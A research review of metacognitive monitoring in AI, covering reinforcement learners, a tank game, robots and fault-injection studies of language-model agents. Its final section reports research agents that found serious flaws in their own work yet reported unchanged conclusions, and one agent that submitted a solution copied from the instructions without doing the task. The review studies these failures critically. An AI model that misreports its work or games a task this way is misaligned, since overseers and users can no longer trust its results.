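
The network also gave the assess stage information about the type and severity of an anomaly. When the data contained both faults at full strength, the truck anomaly activated one group of nodes and the plane anomaly another, except near the edges of each stretch. Within each group, nodes farther from the origin indicated a more severe anomaly. This information could help the system choose a sensible response, such as reconsidering the use of planes without changing the use of trucks.

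Diagnosis was harder in the 2012 experiments. When planes couldn't unload, the count of packages in planes raised the most alarms, as it should. But the count of packages in trucks also crossed the threshold, because a failure in one part of a delivery affects the rest. Cox and colleagues concluded that finding the cause was neither simple nor obvious. Paisner and colleagues built a network that separated two faults, which affect mostly different counts. They left the final step, using the network's output to change strategy, for later work.

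### Comparing stretches of time

The A-distance ignores the order of events within a window. Suppose a robot's wheel normally alternates between turning for one second and stopping for one second. If it starts turning for ten seconds and stopping for ten, it still spends half its time turning, so a detector that tracks only whether the wheel is turning would find no change. Detecting the difference requires a way to compare the order of events.

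Dean Earl Wright III worked on a problem of this kind in a dissertation titled *Finding a Temporal Frame Comparison Function for the Metacognitive Loop*, according to *PhD defense* (2011), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Perlis and Cox list the dissertation among the theses from their project. The notice includes no experimental results, so it shows that the group treated temporal comparison as a research problem but not how well Wright solved it.

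### Learners that remember old worlds

After detecting a change, a learner can keep its current policy, start again, or reuse an earlier policy. Reuse may be best if the world has returned to a state in which that policy worked.

In 2003, Tsumori and Ozawa described a learner that monitors its environment for change and keeps earlier policies in long-term memory. When a familiar environment returns, the learner recalls the matching policy. For example, a warehouse robot could keep one policy for the busy season and another for the rest of the year instead of relearning both every year.

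da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, keep a separate model for each context, meaning each set of conditions the learner has met. Every model predicts what an action will lead to and what reward it will bring. The learner monitors how good these predictions have been recently and uses the model that is doing best, along with the policy that goes with it. If none of the models predicts well enough, it concludes that the context is new and starts another model.

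This approach combines two stages of the metacognitive loop. The learner detects a change when its predictions become poor, then compares the models to identify what the world has changed to. It can't explain why the world changed, but it doesn't need to if it already has a suitable policy.

Keeping old policies should work better than a full reset when old conditions return fairly often. Suppose a system loses 1,000 units of reward when it relearns from scratch and 50 when it tests its stored policies. If q is the chance that one of them suits the new conditions, a system that tests first loses 50 + (1 − q) · 1,000 on average. This is less than 1,000 whenever q is above 5%, so keeping old policies is worthwhile even if only one change in ten brings back familiar conditions. The calculation assumes that the test identifies the right policy. A system that confidently chooses the wrong one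 could lose much more than 50.

Noise makes such mistakes more likely. If rewards vary a lot by chance, even a good model will have runs of bad predictions, and the learner may switch models or create a new one when nothing has changed. In *RL-CD*, a shorter paper, da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006) said they were still developing a version that could deal with noisy environments. *Reinforcement learning-based control of traffic lights in non-stationary environments* (Oliveira, Bazzan and colleagues, 2006) applied context detection to a more realistic problem, controlling traffic lights in a detailed simulator. Traffic suits the method because its patterns, such as the morning rush, repeat every day.

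The Maryland group's 2006 grid experiments could not have shown the value of memory, because the rewards switched only once per run and never returned to an earlier arrangement. Like the loops in those experiments, context detection would be unable to detect an improvement in a place that the learner avoids.

### Learning without a detector

A learner can also adapt without detecting change, as the standard Q-learner does, and so avoid false alarms. With a learning rate of 0.5, four updates reduce the weight of an old estimate to 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

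Continual learning should beat a full reset when changes are small or gradual, or affect only a few states, because most of the old estimates are still right. The grid results after slight changes fit this expectation. Continual learning is a poor choice when the learner avoids the place that has changed, because it updates the old estimate for an action only when it takes that action again.

A detector is therefore worth using only if it improves on a strong alternative that adds almost no overhead. It is most likely to do so when changes are abrupt and rare, and when waiting for the old estimates to fade would cause large losses.

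### Trust in one's own updates

When the learning process itself goes wrong, learning more can make performance worse. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, propose a learner that monitors the reliability of its own updates. It has a trust score between 0 and 1, which falls quickly when its prediction errors become erratic and rises slowly when they settle down. Lower trust is meant to reduce the learning rate, so the learner makes smaller changes to its policy.

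Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a learner trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. PPO estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected, and makes the better ones more likely. They took 23 saved copies of the learner from one training run and disrupted their learning by reversing the sign of each estimate with probability p. They then stopped the disruption and compared how ordinary PPO and PPO with the monitor recovered.

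On average, the disruption multiplies an estimate by 1 − 2p. The tested values of p were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.3, the estimates still point the right way but are only 40% as strong. At 0.5 they cancel out, and at 0.7 they favour the worse actions. Smaller updates clearly help at 0.7, because every update tends to do harm.

The monitored learner had the higher final return in 13 of the 23 comparisons and recovered more efficiently in 12. A fair coin would give 13 or more heads in 23 tosses about 34% of the time, and 12 or more half the time. The overall result is hard to distinguish from no effect, especially because all the copies came from the same run.

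The recovery results vary with the depth of the collapse:

| Collapse | Share of performance lost | Comparisons | Monitored learner recovered better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Less than 30% | 11 | 4 |
| Moderate | 30% to 50% | 8 | 6 |
| Severe | 50% or more | 4 | 2 |

Six wins out of eight after moderate collapses is encouraging, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 14% of the time. After mild collapses, ordinary PPO recovered better in seven of eleven cases. This resembles the Maryland group's finding that a loop can do harm when little is wrong.

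The tested monitor also differs from the one that Zhang and colleagues define. Their trust score depends on the variance of prediction errors, but the learner in the experiments cut its learning rate by 15% when its return dropped sharply from one update to the next. This rule monitors performance, much like the checks in the 2006 grid experiments, so the experiments don't test whether a learner can use internal signals to judge the reliability of its own learning.

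Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their framework substantially reduces late training failures when rewards are corrupted. But the experiments they describe reverse the learner's internal estimates without corrupting its rewards, and the researchers don't report how many late failures occurred. They also compared the monitor with a fixed schedule for lowering the learning rate, but they used only three saved copies and reported no figures. At most, the study supports the claim that temporarily lowering the learning rate after a moderate collapse improves adaptation, and it is weak evidence for explicit self-monitoring.

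### When actions stop working

A comparison of humans and deep reinforcement learners, published in March 2026, provides stronger evidence for explicit monitoring. Both groups learned from rewards while their control over the outcome changed, so their actions sometimes worked as intended and sometimes had less effect. The learner has to work out whether it chose badly or its choice made no difference, because better choices only help in the first case.

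The deep learners could solve the task only when the researchers designed them to predict their own action prediction errors, roughly the differences between an action's expected and actual results. With this addition, they adjusted to changes in control in much the same way as the human participants.

The extra prediction could have helped even if the learners never used it to monitor themselves, because training a neural network to predict something additional often improves what it learns in general. A second result makes this explanation less likely. When the researchers trained the learners to overestimate or underestimate how much control they had, the learners developed distinctive problems in their behaviour. These partly matched the behaviour of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits. Since changing the estimate changed their behaviour, the learners were probably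 using the estimate to decide what to do.

This supports monitoring one quantity that the researchers knew would matter. They built the monitor for a task in which control would change, much as a designer adds a progress check to a robot that might get stuck. A general-purpose loop would have to work out for itself that it should monitor control.

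## Case studies with a tank game and robots

The Maryland group's best example of a program discovering its own repair comes from Bolo, a video game in which players command simulated tanks. The group also connected the metacognitive loop to simulated and real robots, but published almost no measurements of how the robots performed. A similar robot system from 2026 has better evidence, including a comparison with the same system without its checks.

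### The tank and the pillbox

Bolo's battlefield has roads, swamps, walls, refuelling bases and gun emplacements called pillboxes. According to Haidarian and colleagues, a neutral pillbox fires on every tank, but once a player captures it, it fires only on the other players' tanks. Capturing pillboxes is therefore an important strategy.

The group's player started with a three-step plan, which Anderson and colleagues described in 2007. It finds the nearest pillbox, drives over it to capture it, and repeats until it has them all. The plan works as long as the pillboxes have no armour, but a tank can't drive over an armoured pillbox, and the pillbox shoots at it. Without the loop, the tank keeps trying to drive forward until the pillbox destroys it. The game then provides a new tank, which makes the same mistake, and this can repeat forever.

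The player with the loop loses its first tank in the same way, but then it changes its plan:

1. **Note.** The "move to" action comes with an expectation that moving won't destroy the tank. The game sets a flag when it issues a new tank, so the loop can detect the loss by checking the flag.
2. **Assess.** The loop traces the loss to a possible model error, and then to an error in the player's procedure for capturing pillboxes.
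3. **Guide.** It selects a response called hypothesis-driven operator refinement. An operator is a planner's description of an action and its effects.
4. The player compares its sensor readings from failed attempts with those from successful ones, and finds that the pillbox's armour level was different.
5. It searches for an action that lowers armour. It doesn't know of one, so it tests actions whose effect on armour is unknown.
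6. It finds that firing lowers the armour, and adds firing to its plan for capturing a pillbox.

The next tank shoots at the pillbox until the armour reaches zero, then drives over it.

The accounts differ slightly on how the player narrows its search. In the 2007 version, a heuristic (a rule of thumb) ranks the differences between successes and failures if there are several. Haidarian and colleagues describe one that ranks the actions by how likely they are to have the desired effect. The player may have used both.

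The loop detects this problem rather late. The tank is already in trouble when it fails to get past the pillbox. With an expectation that each move should finish within a certain time, the loop could have detected the problem while the tank was still intact. The delay matters little in a game that replaces lost tanks, but a destroyed robot can't go back and compare its sensor readings.

### What the designers supplied

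In 2008, Schmill and colleagues explained that they had deliberately used a simple planner instead of spending their time perfecting it. They made sure that it could refine and modify its plans, then added a metacognitive component to use those abilities when a plan failed. The discovery therefore depended on several parts:

| Part | What it did | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Note, assess, guide cycle and abstract failure categories | Linked the lost tank to a faulty procedure | The general-purpose loop |
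| Expectation of survival | Detected the loss | A general idea, connected by hand to a flag in Bolo |
| Planner and controllers | Moved the tank, fired its gun and altered the terrain | Supplied for Bolo |
| Armour reading | Distinguished the failures from the successes | Supplied for Bolo |
| Operator refinement | Compared past attempts and tested actions | An existing planning method, supplied as one of the player's responses |
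| Ranking heuristic | Decided what to try first | Supplied with the player |

Operator refinement accounted for most of the recovery from the failed plan. Haidarian and colleagues cite earlier research on this method by Gil in 1994 and Wang in 1995, who studied planners that learn through experiment and practice. The loop contributed by detecting that the plan had failed and selecting this method in response.

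The circumstances also suited the method. The player had already captured some unarmoured pillboxes, so it could compare its failures with earlier successes, which would have been impossible if every pillbox had been armoured from the start. It could also sense armour and remove it with a single action. A problem that required two new actions in the right order would have been much harder, because testing them one at a time might never reveal that they work together.

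### What one success can establish

The single success in the Bolo case is enough to show that a planner with these parts can recover from a danger its original plan didn't cover. The case also lets readers follow the repair from the failed expectation to the revised plan, which an average score wouldn't.

But one success doesn't show how often the method works. The designers chose the obstacle, and they knew the tank had a gun. If the player could recover from only two of ten possible changes to the game, a paper about one of those two would read just like a paper about a player that could recover from all ten. To judge the method, readers would need a list of every change the group tried, including any the player couldn't recover from.

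Anderson and colleagues say that the tank with the loop "performs much better", and Schmill and colleagues say that it copes more flexibly with changes to the battlefield. Like Haidarian and colleagues, they give no score and don't report how many pillboxes the player captured, how many tanks it lost or how many actions it tested before it tried firing.

The comparison is also too easy. The tank without the loop can't change its plan at all, so any method that eventually tries something new will beat it. A better control would have the same planner and operator refinement, with a simple rule to start refining after losing a tank. If that player did equally well, operator refinement would explain the improvement, and the loop's diagnosis would have added nothing in this case.

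A second control would test actions in random order. If one of n untried actions works, random testing without repeats takes (n + 1)/2 tests on average, or 5.5 tests when there are ten actions. The ranking heuristic is useful only if it finds the working action in fewer tests than that.

The loop's diagnosis should matter most when the same symptom can have different causes. A player might lose tanks because its plan is wrong or because a faulty sensor hides the pillbox until the tank is too close. Starting operator refinement after every loss would waste time when the sensor is at fault, and a good diagnosis would avoid this. The Bolo papers describe only failures caused by a wrong plan.

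### Learning from collisions

The group had already designed a robot that would learn from its failures. *RGL Study in a Hybrid Real-Time System* (Hennacy, Swamy and Perlis, 2003) describes a simulated Khepera, a robot with two wheels, a gripping arm and eight infrared sensors. "RGL" stands for reasoning guided learning, in which a system uses its goals, and its success in reaching them, to decide when and what to learn.

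A neural network converts the robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. When the robot hits something, a built-in reflex overrides the network and backs the robot away. The robot then stops, and a separate reasoner decides whether to modify an existing strategy or create a new one. A strategy is a set of training examples and the network settings they produce. To build one, the robot keeps its record of what led up to the collision, replaces the point of collision with a better one found by trial and error, and retrains the network.

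The reasoner chooses between old and new strategies by grouping similar collisions. Suppose the robot hits the left wall of a long hallway. It learns to steer away, crosses the hallway and hits the right wall. Because its sensors are symmetrical, the second collision is a mirror image of the first, so the robot can swap its left and right readings and reuse the same strategy.

A corner is harder because the robot needs to have hit the walls often enough to recognise that a corner is a different kind of problem. If the robot reaches the corner too early, it may mistake the corner for another wall and change a strategy that was working. Hennacy and colleagues expect further collisions to correct such mistakes eventually.

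This design has a more substantial assess stage than the group's train-dialogue program, because the robot has to work out whether it has met this kind of failure before. But the paper only describes the design, with no collision counts, training times or comparison with a robot that lacks the reasoner. Hennacy and colleagues also write that their way of recognising corners was still "under consideration".

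Later papers by the group treat the study as evidence of improvement. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues listed robotic navigation among the kinds of system whose performance the loop can improve, and in 2007 they wrote that the robot behaves better during training and learns to navigate more quickly. Both papers cite the 2003 study, which reports neither result. The group may have observed these improvements in later runs, but the 2007 paper gives no figures for them either.

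### Rescue robots and real machines

Perlis and Cox describe a similar use of collisions in their 2012 project report. The project's simulated search-and-rescue robots find and collect items of interest while avoiding obstacles. An increase in collisions violates an expectation, and a metacognitive component then adjusts how far the robot stays from obstacles, how fast it moves and how long it plans its path. The component's ontologies were compatible with those of the group's shared module.

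The report gives no results for these robots, and counting collisions alone wouldn't be enough to evaluate them. A robot that slows down and stays well away from everything will probably hit less, but it may also collect less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adjustment reduces a robot's collisions from 6 to 2 an hour and the items it collects from 12 to 8. Because it collects one fewer item for each collision it avoids, the change is worthwhile only if avoiding a collision matters more than collecting an item.

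The obvious control is a robot that uses the cautious settings from the start. If it did as well as the robot with the loop, monitoring collisions would be unnecessary. The loop should have an advantage when conditions vary, because it could let the robot move quickly in open areas and slow it down among rubble. But it would also need a rule for leaving the cautious settings once the danger had passed, and Perlis and Cox don't mention one.

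By 2012 the group had configured the software that guided its simulated Mars rover to connect to physical mobile robots at the Naval Research Laboratory, Franklin & Marshall College and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The group had also built controllers and test courses for two robots called Corobots. This shows that the software could exchange data with real machines, but Perlis and Cox don't describe a fault that the loop detected or repaired on any of these robots, or report how the Corobots performed on the test courses.

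They mention a new method for recognising colours that was robust across different lighting, but this improves the robots' vision and isn't evidence for the metacognitive loop.

### A robot that checks every action

In *META-Robot*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a large language model writes programs to control a robot. The model divides a task into subtasks and writes conditions that should be true after each action. For example, after the robot tries to grasp a tennis ball, the system accepts the grasp only if the gripper is neither fully open nor closed with nothing in it.

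If a required condition is false, the system revises the code around the failed action and tries again, up to a limit. If the retries fail, it records the problem and continues with the rest of the task. When the whole task fails, it examines the record of which conditions were true before and after each action. It can then change the program or how it observes and checks the robot's progress, and run the task again from the beginning. It stores repairs that work, along with the conditions for checking them, for use in later tasks.

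These conditions are expectations in the metacognitive loop's sense. The language model writes them, which takes much less engineering work than the Maryland module, whose initial expectations came from the host's designer. But because the model writes both the program and the conditions, it can make the same mistake in both. If it misreads an instruction about which cup to move, the robot may move the wrong cup and still pass the check.

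Feng and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark of object-handling tasks that changes either the positions of objects or the task itself. They also ran a version without the conditions. These are the success rates, in per cent, with GPT-6 Astra as the language model. The last column is for ASPIRE, an earlier system that also turns successful repairs into reusable skills.

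| Task set | What changed | Full system | Without conditions | ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Positions | 99.6 | 91.0 | 98.0 |
| Object | Task | 99.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Goal | Positions | 85.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Goal | Task | 69.8 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| Spatial | Positions | 89.25 | 72.0 | 51.0 |
| Spatial | Task | 95.8 | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Removing the conditions lowers the success rate in all six settings, by an average of 15 percentage points. The Bolo study lacks this kind of comparison, in which the reduced version is still a capable system. Feng and colleagues advise caution about the results for changed positions in the Spatial set, because the full system's result covers only eight of the available tasks.

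The conditions don't explain all of the system's lead over ASPIRE. In the three settings where that lead is largest, about half of it remains when the conditions are removed. The choice of language model also matters. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system scored 72.2% on the Goal tasks with changed positions, lower than ASPIRE's score.

The comparison also doesn't show why the conditions help. A failed condition gives the robot another attempt, and extra attempts can raise the success rate even if the diagnosis is poor. Giving the version without conditions the same number of retries, at random points in the task, would separate the effect of retrying from the effect of diagnosis.

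On a real two-armed robot, with a different language model (GPT-5.6 Sol), the system succeeded in 44 of 56 trials, or 78.6%. There were eight trials of each task:

- Moving a tennis ball, stacking cups in a given order, and comparing the weights of bottles: 8 out of 8 each
- Putting several objects in a box: 7 out of 8
- Folding a towel, and stacking breakfast items: 5 out of 8 each
- Inserting a plug: 3 out of 8

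Eight trials per task is so few that a robot with a 69% success rate would still succeed in all eight about one time in twenty. Feng and colleagues tested the system without the conditions only in simulation, so the real-robot trials measure how well the whole system works but not how much the checks contribute.

In the towel and breakfast tasks, the robot's checks depended heavily on what it could sense. Cameras can't easily reveal whether a gripper has touched a thin towel or just the table under it. Without feedback from its joints and gripper, the robot failed every trial of both tasks. In a simulated task with a thin, rigid sheet, the same kind of feedback raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. The Bolo player similarly depended on its armour reading.

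Feng and colleagues also tested whether the stored skills and conditions help with new tasks when the system can't debug its programs or add to its libraries. They gave it random selections from the libraries and ran it on longer tasks:

| Share of the library kept | Success with changed tasks | Success with swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| 75% | 40.2% | 8.0% |
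| 100% | 37.0% | 8.2% |

Some of the stored knowledge clearly transfers, but keeping more of it doesn't reliably help. With swapped positions, the system did better with half the library than with all of it. Irrelevant entries may have misled the system, or that half may have been a lucky selection. Feng and colleagues say they can't tell which without repeating the test on many different selections.

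## Tests with injected faults and studies of recorded failures

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system or its surroundings and measuring how well the system recovers. The experimenter knows what broke and when, and can run the same task without the fault for comparison. The reward switches in the 2006 grid experiments were a simple example.

Testing a metacognitive loop with injected faults takes four sets of runs: with and without the fault, each with and without the loop. The runs with the loop but no fault are easy to leave out, but they reveal false alarms and help show whether the loop helps with the fault in particular. If the loop raises performance just as much when nothing is broken, it has improved the system in general without making it more tolerant of perturbations.

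### The simulated Mars rover

In 2008, Schmill and colleagues described a simulated Mars rover that is a testbed for this kind of experiment. A planner works out routes between points on a map, taking the rover's limited resources into account. The loop's expectations come from the controller's models of what each action should do.

The rover's two example faults, a blocked route and a faulty sensor, can look alike. If the rover doesn't seem to reach a point on time, a rock may be in the way, or the rover may have arrived but have a faulty position sensor. Planning a new route helps if there is a rock but wastes time if the sensor is wrong, so the loop's diagnosis matters here in a way it didn't in the tank game.

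Schmill and colleagues also wanted to test faults that cross the boundaries between components. For example, a user might phrase a command in an unfamiliar way, or conflicting security policies might block access to the rover's pictures. In 2008 the rover was running scripts of scientific goals while the software monitored its expectations, but the group was still revising the language interface to work with the loop.

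By 2012 the testbed had almost everything a controlled experiment needs. Perlis and Cox describe programs that send goals and perturbations to the simulation over a network, and others that score the rovers' progress, but they don't report any scores. They also claim that the loop improved every system the group tried, including robot navigation, again without giving figures. They list a 2011 book chapter by Schmill and colleagues, *The metacognitive loop and reasoning about anomalies*, among the project's publications, but quote no results from it. The pilot studies that Haidarian and colleagues summarised in 2010 covered dialogue, reinforcement learning and the tank game, but not the rover.

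### Open errors and plausible wrong answers

More recent experiments inject faults into language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a software tool, and reads the results. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. A typical task might require an agent to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which gives 2,000 test cases.

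Some faults are open errors, which produce an explicit failure message, such as the "404" code for a missing page. Others are hidden errors, which produce a reply in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can affect only the first call to a tool or every call.

An agent could avoid a fault by luck if it chose a different tool. To prevent this, the software attaches the fault to whichever of several interchangeable tools the agent calls first. Every model also gets the same false replies.

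Zhu and colleagues measured recovery separately from success at the whole task. An agent recovers if it meets the fault and responds sensibly, by trying again, finding another route, or stopping when no route exists. These are the average recovery rates of nine models, in per cent, when their instructions warned them that tools might fail:

| Fault | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Open error | 81.4 | 38.1 |
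| Plausible wrong output | 27.7 | 17.6 |

Recovery was about 37 percentage points lower for wrong outputs than for open errors, averaged over both durations. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, but Zhu and colleagues note that recovery from permanent open errors was already low, so it could not fall as far.

An agent that receives an error message doesn't have to detect the problem itself, which is the purpose of the note stage. A user's "no" helps a dialogue system in much the same way. To detect a wrong output, the agent needs its own expectation, for example that a shop can't have minus six items in stock. Some wrong outputs don't violate any reasonable expectation. If a tool returns yesterday's share price instead of today's, an agent with no other source may be unable to tell.

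### What a warning changes

The averages above come from agents that expected trouble. Without the warning, most did much worse. These are the shares of whole tasks, in per cent, that two of the models completed:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.00 | 76.25 | 71.25 | 68.75 |
| Open error, first call | 49.00 | 75.50 | 59.75 | 65.25 |
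| Open error, every call | 27.00 | 39.50 | 30.00 | 42.50 |
| Wrong output, first call | 5.75 | 27.75 | 6.75 | 43.25 |
| Wrong output, every call | 6.00 | 25.25 | 9.00 | 34.00 |

An open error on the first call is one of the easiest faults to repair, because the model only has to call the tool again. Claude's success rate still fell by 28 points without the warning, but by less than one point with it. So the model could make the repair but often didn't unless warned. This supports the Maryland group's view that simple, general responses are useful, and suggests that a system may need something to prompt it to use them.

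The warning told the agents that tools might fail and also outlined ways to recover. Zhu and colleagues didn't test these two parts separately, so the gain could come from better detection, better repairs or both.

The effect of false alarms is also unclear. Success on tasks without faults hardly changed between the two sets of runs, but Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in the runs with faults, so this result doesn't show that the warning is harmless when nothing is wrong. A wary agent might call a working tool twice or reject a correct but surprising answer, and a test would need to count these mistakes.

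Recovery also depended on which alternatives to the broken tool were available. Agents recovered best when a task offered a simple substitute. They did worse when the task allowed only one fixed sequence of tools, and worse still as the network of alternatives became more complicated.

Zhu and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.85 points in success without faults but only 4.88 points in recovery. This large difference suggests that recovery is a partly separate skill, but it comes from a line fitted to only six models, which differ in training as well as size.

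### Moved buttons, pop-ups and lost taps

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, injected faults into phone tasks. They started from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in ordinary Android apps, in which software checks whether the agent has completed each task. They added 24 types of disturbance in three groups:

- **What the agent sees.** The text gets bigger, for example, or the screen rotates.
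- **What the phone does next.** An advertisement, notification or permission request appears.
- **What happens to the agent's action.** A tap takes effect late or has no effect.

They tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using the same disturbance in the same task. Overall success fell by 13 to 36 points. The upper end of this range is less reliable because two of the models' scores without the disturbance come from the paper that introduced those models. For the other six, success fell by 13 to 25 points.

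Liu and colleagues then inspected the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from the failed runs by hand and found four common patterns. Some agents kept tapping the place where a button used to be, occasionally dozens of times, like the robot at the fence. Some carried on with their plan after a tap had silently failed. Some treated an advertisement as part of the task, and others closed it correctly but then lost track of what they had been doing.

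Lost taps did the least damage overall, because an agent that sees no change on the screen usually tries the same tap again. Retrying wastes time when the button has moved, since the second tap misses too. Both faults begin with a tap that doesn't work, so the agent has to tell them apart in the assess stage.

### A self-check before every action

To repair these failures, Liu and colleagues added a procedure called Test-Time Introspective Recovery. Before each action, the same language model that controls the phone examines the latest screenshot and recent actions. It answers four questions, one for each pattern of failure:

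1. Is the agent stuck in a loop?
2. Did the last action have its intended effect?
3. Is something unrelated covering the screen?
4. Does the screen still belong to the task?

If it finds a problem, it gets a limited number of actions to fix the problem, with instructions suited to that type of problem. For an advertisement, the instructions are to close it without engaging with its content. Control then returns to the main agent. This process is very close to the metacognitive loop's note, assess and guide steps, with a prompted language model in place of the Maryland ontologies.

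Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on one model, GUI-Owl-7B, with all four combinations of conditions. These are the numbers of failed tasks out of 116:

| Condition | Without self-check | With self-check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 44 | 35 | 9 |
| Disturbance | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The self-check prevented about as many failures on clean tasks as on disturbed ones. The disturbances added 16 failures without it (60 − 44) and 15 with it (50 − 35). So the self-check made the agent better at using a phone but hardly more tolerant of perturbations.

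Liu and colleagues interpret the clean result differently, concluding that the four patterns are general weaknesses that the disturbances merely expose, and that the self-check corrects them wherever they occur. This is plausible, since an agent can get stuck in a loop on an undisturbed phone. But the agent with the self-check also gets extra model calls and chances to act. Giving a control agent the same number of extra calls, with only a general instruction to think again, would test whether the four questions matter.

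The numbers are also small. The main results imply that GUI-Owl-7B failed 42 clean tasks, while the comparison above starts from 44, so a difference of a task or two means little. The four questions came from failures on this same benchmark, so testing whether the self-check can handle unanticipated faults would require disturbances that played no part in its design.

### Minitap and its loop detector

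Minitap's phone agent works on the ordinary AndroidWorld tasks, without injected faults. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied it by ablation, removing one part at a time and measuring what changed. The agent divides its work among several language-model components, and two of its mechanisms are meant to stop it getting stuck.

One is **prompted self-review**. The component that chooses actions has instructions to check the agent's earlier reasoning for repeated failures and change strategy when it finds them.

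The other is a **loop detector**, which is fixed code. It compares screens and actions, and raises an alarm if any of these things happens:

- The agent takes the same action on the same screen three times within 12 steps.
- Three actions in a row leave the screen unchanged.
- The last eight steps include no more than two different screens.

After two alarms without any new screen, the detector marks the current part of the plan as failed and hands control to the planner. This matches the Maryland group's idea of trying another response when a repair fails. It also avoids relying on a language model to detect its own loops.

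In the February 2026 version of the paper, the full system solved all 116 tasks, and removing "meta-cognitive reasoning" reduced success to 91%. This comparison treats monitoring as a single component, so it is weaker evidence for self-monitoring than it appears.

A revision in November 2026 tested the loop detector separately. Removing it changed success by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The revision has no separate result for prompted self-review. It reports a gain of 11.7 points from the mechanisms together, but the loop detector was inactive in that comparison, so it can't have contributed.

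The detector could still be slightly useful. When Favreau and colleagues repeated 90 tasks to check whether the time of a run affected the results, success differed by 5.6 points, and even that wasn't statistically significant. An experiment with so much variation could easily miss a benefit of two or three points. The self-review may also break some loops before the detector reacts, so removing the detector alone would underestimate its value. Testing the agent with neither mechanism, with each one alone and with both would show whether this happens.

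The detector may never have had much room to improve results. Favreau and colleagues had examined the 42 failures of an earlier agent that used a single language model, and attributed five to repetitive loops. Even perfect loop detection would have rescued only about 4% of the 116 tasks. Twelve failures happened because the agent entered text incorrectly and proceeded as if it were correct. Minitap handles these by reading the text back from the phone and comparing it with the intended text. This also checks an expectation against the result, but only for one common fault.

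The February score also looks optimistic compared with the November runs. The initial version of the system succeeded in 193 of 232 runs, or about 83%, on a mix of cloud emulators and physical phones.

Training can also reduce loops. Favreau and colleagues cite DeLoop, which trained a small language model to avoid repeating a tool call that returns the same result. The share of tasks with such loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, with no monitor running alongside the model.

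### What a record of failures can add

Fault injection can establish cause and effect. If two sets of runs differ only in whether a tool is broken, any difference in their results beyond chance is due to the broken tool. The same reasoning applies to adding or removing a monitor. But the metacognitive loop is meant to handle faults nobody has anticipated, and experimenters can't deliberately inject those.

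Records of ordinary failures cover some of those. Researchers let systems work, record the failures and sort them into types, as Favreau and colleagues did with the 42 failures. The records show which failures occur and how often. They can suggest that a monitor would have helped, but researchers have no matching runs with the monitor for comparison.

### A missing loop in research agents

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out a research project from the initial idea to a written report and a review of their own work. They concluded that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check results against the evidence, revise what doesn't hold up, and question whether the method was sound.

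They based 100 tasks on published papers in seven scientific fields, giving the agents the background and an unresolved problem but withholding the papers' findings. Eight agents attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. The researchers reached their diagnosis in four steps:

1. Experts read complete runs, including the code, logs and data, and wrote down the failures they found. They grouped these until further runs revealed no new types, and ended up with 45 patterns.
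2. Three experts labelled the same 50 runs and refined the categories over five rounds. Their agreement reached 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
3. An AI judge with access to all the files labelled the 800 runs. On the 50 that the experts had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75 for individual patterns. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, scored 0.53.
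4. Fei and colleagues sorted the patterns under four causes, and interpreted three of the causes as different breaks in one missing loop.

The judge recorded 12,712 instances of the patterns, or about 16 per run. Crashes, broken commands and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the instances. In the most common pattern, found in 660 of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged.

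In the Maryland group's terms, these agents completed the note stage and at least part of the assess stage, but didn't go on to the guide stage. "Missing loop" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the most common failure, since much of the loop was there. Fei and colleagues also report that the agents often reached the right judgment but didn't act on it.

One run shows how hard it can be to judge such a failure. The agent had to solve six problems, and its score was the average of the six results. One result, at −12.1, was far worse than the rest. The agent identified it as the main weakness, made one more attempt, decided that it didn't have enough data to improve, and switched to a problem it was already doing well on. That raised one result from 0.38 to 0.79 and the average by about 0.07. Making the −12.1 a tenth less negative would have raised the average by 0.20. Fei and colleagues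 count this as misallocated effort, and they're right if the bad result could be improved, but moving on was sensible if the agent was right about the data.

In another run, the agent had to learn from data how to solve an equation. The instructions stated the exact solution, and the agent found it and submitted it without reading the data. Its error was close to zero, so an ordinary performance check would have found no anomaly. Detecting this failure requires an expectation about how the agent gets its answer.

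### How far the diagnosis goes

The individual patterns have better support than the overall diagnosis of a missing loop, because experts and the judge labelled the patterns, while the diagnosis is the researchers' explanation of what the patterns have in common. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in their labels for the group that includes the most common failure, because failures in that group are harder to identify than a mismatch between a report and its code.

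The study has no human comparison either. Fei and colleagues contrast the agents with a researcher who must fix a broken result before publishing, but human researchers also publish work with flaws they know about. Giving the same tasks to people and applying the same labels would show how unusual the agents are.

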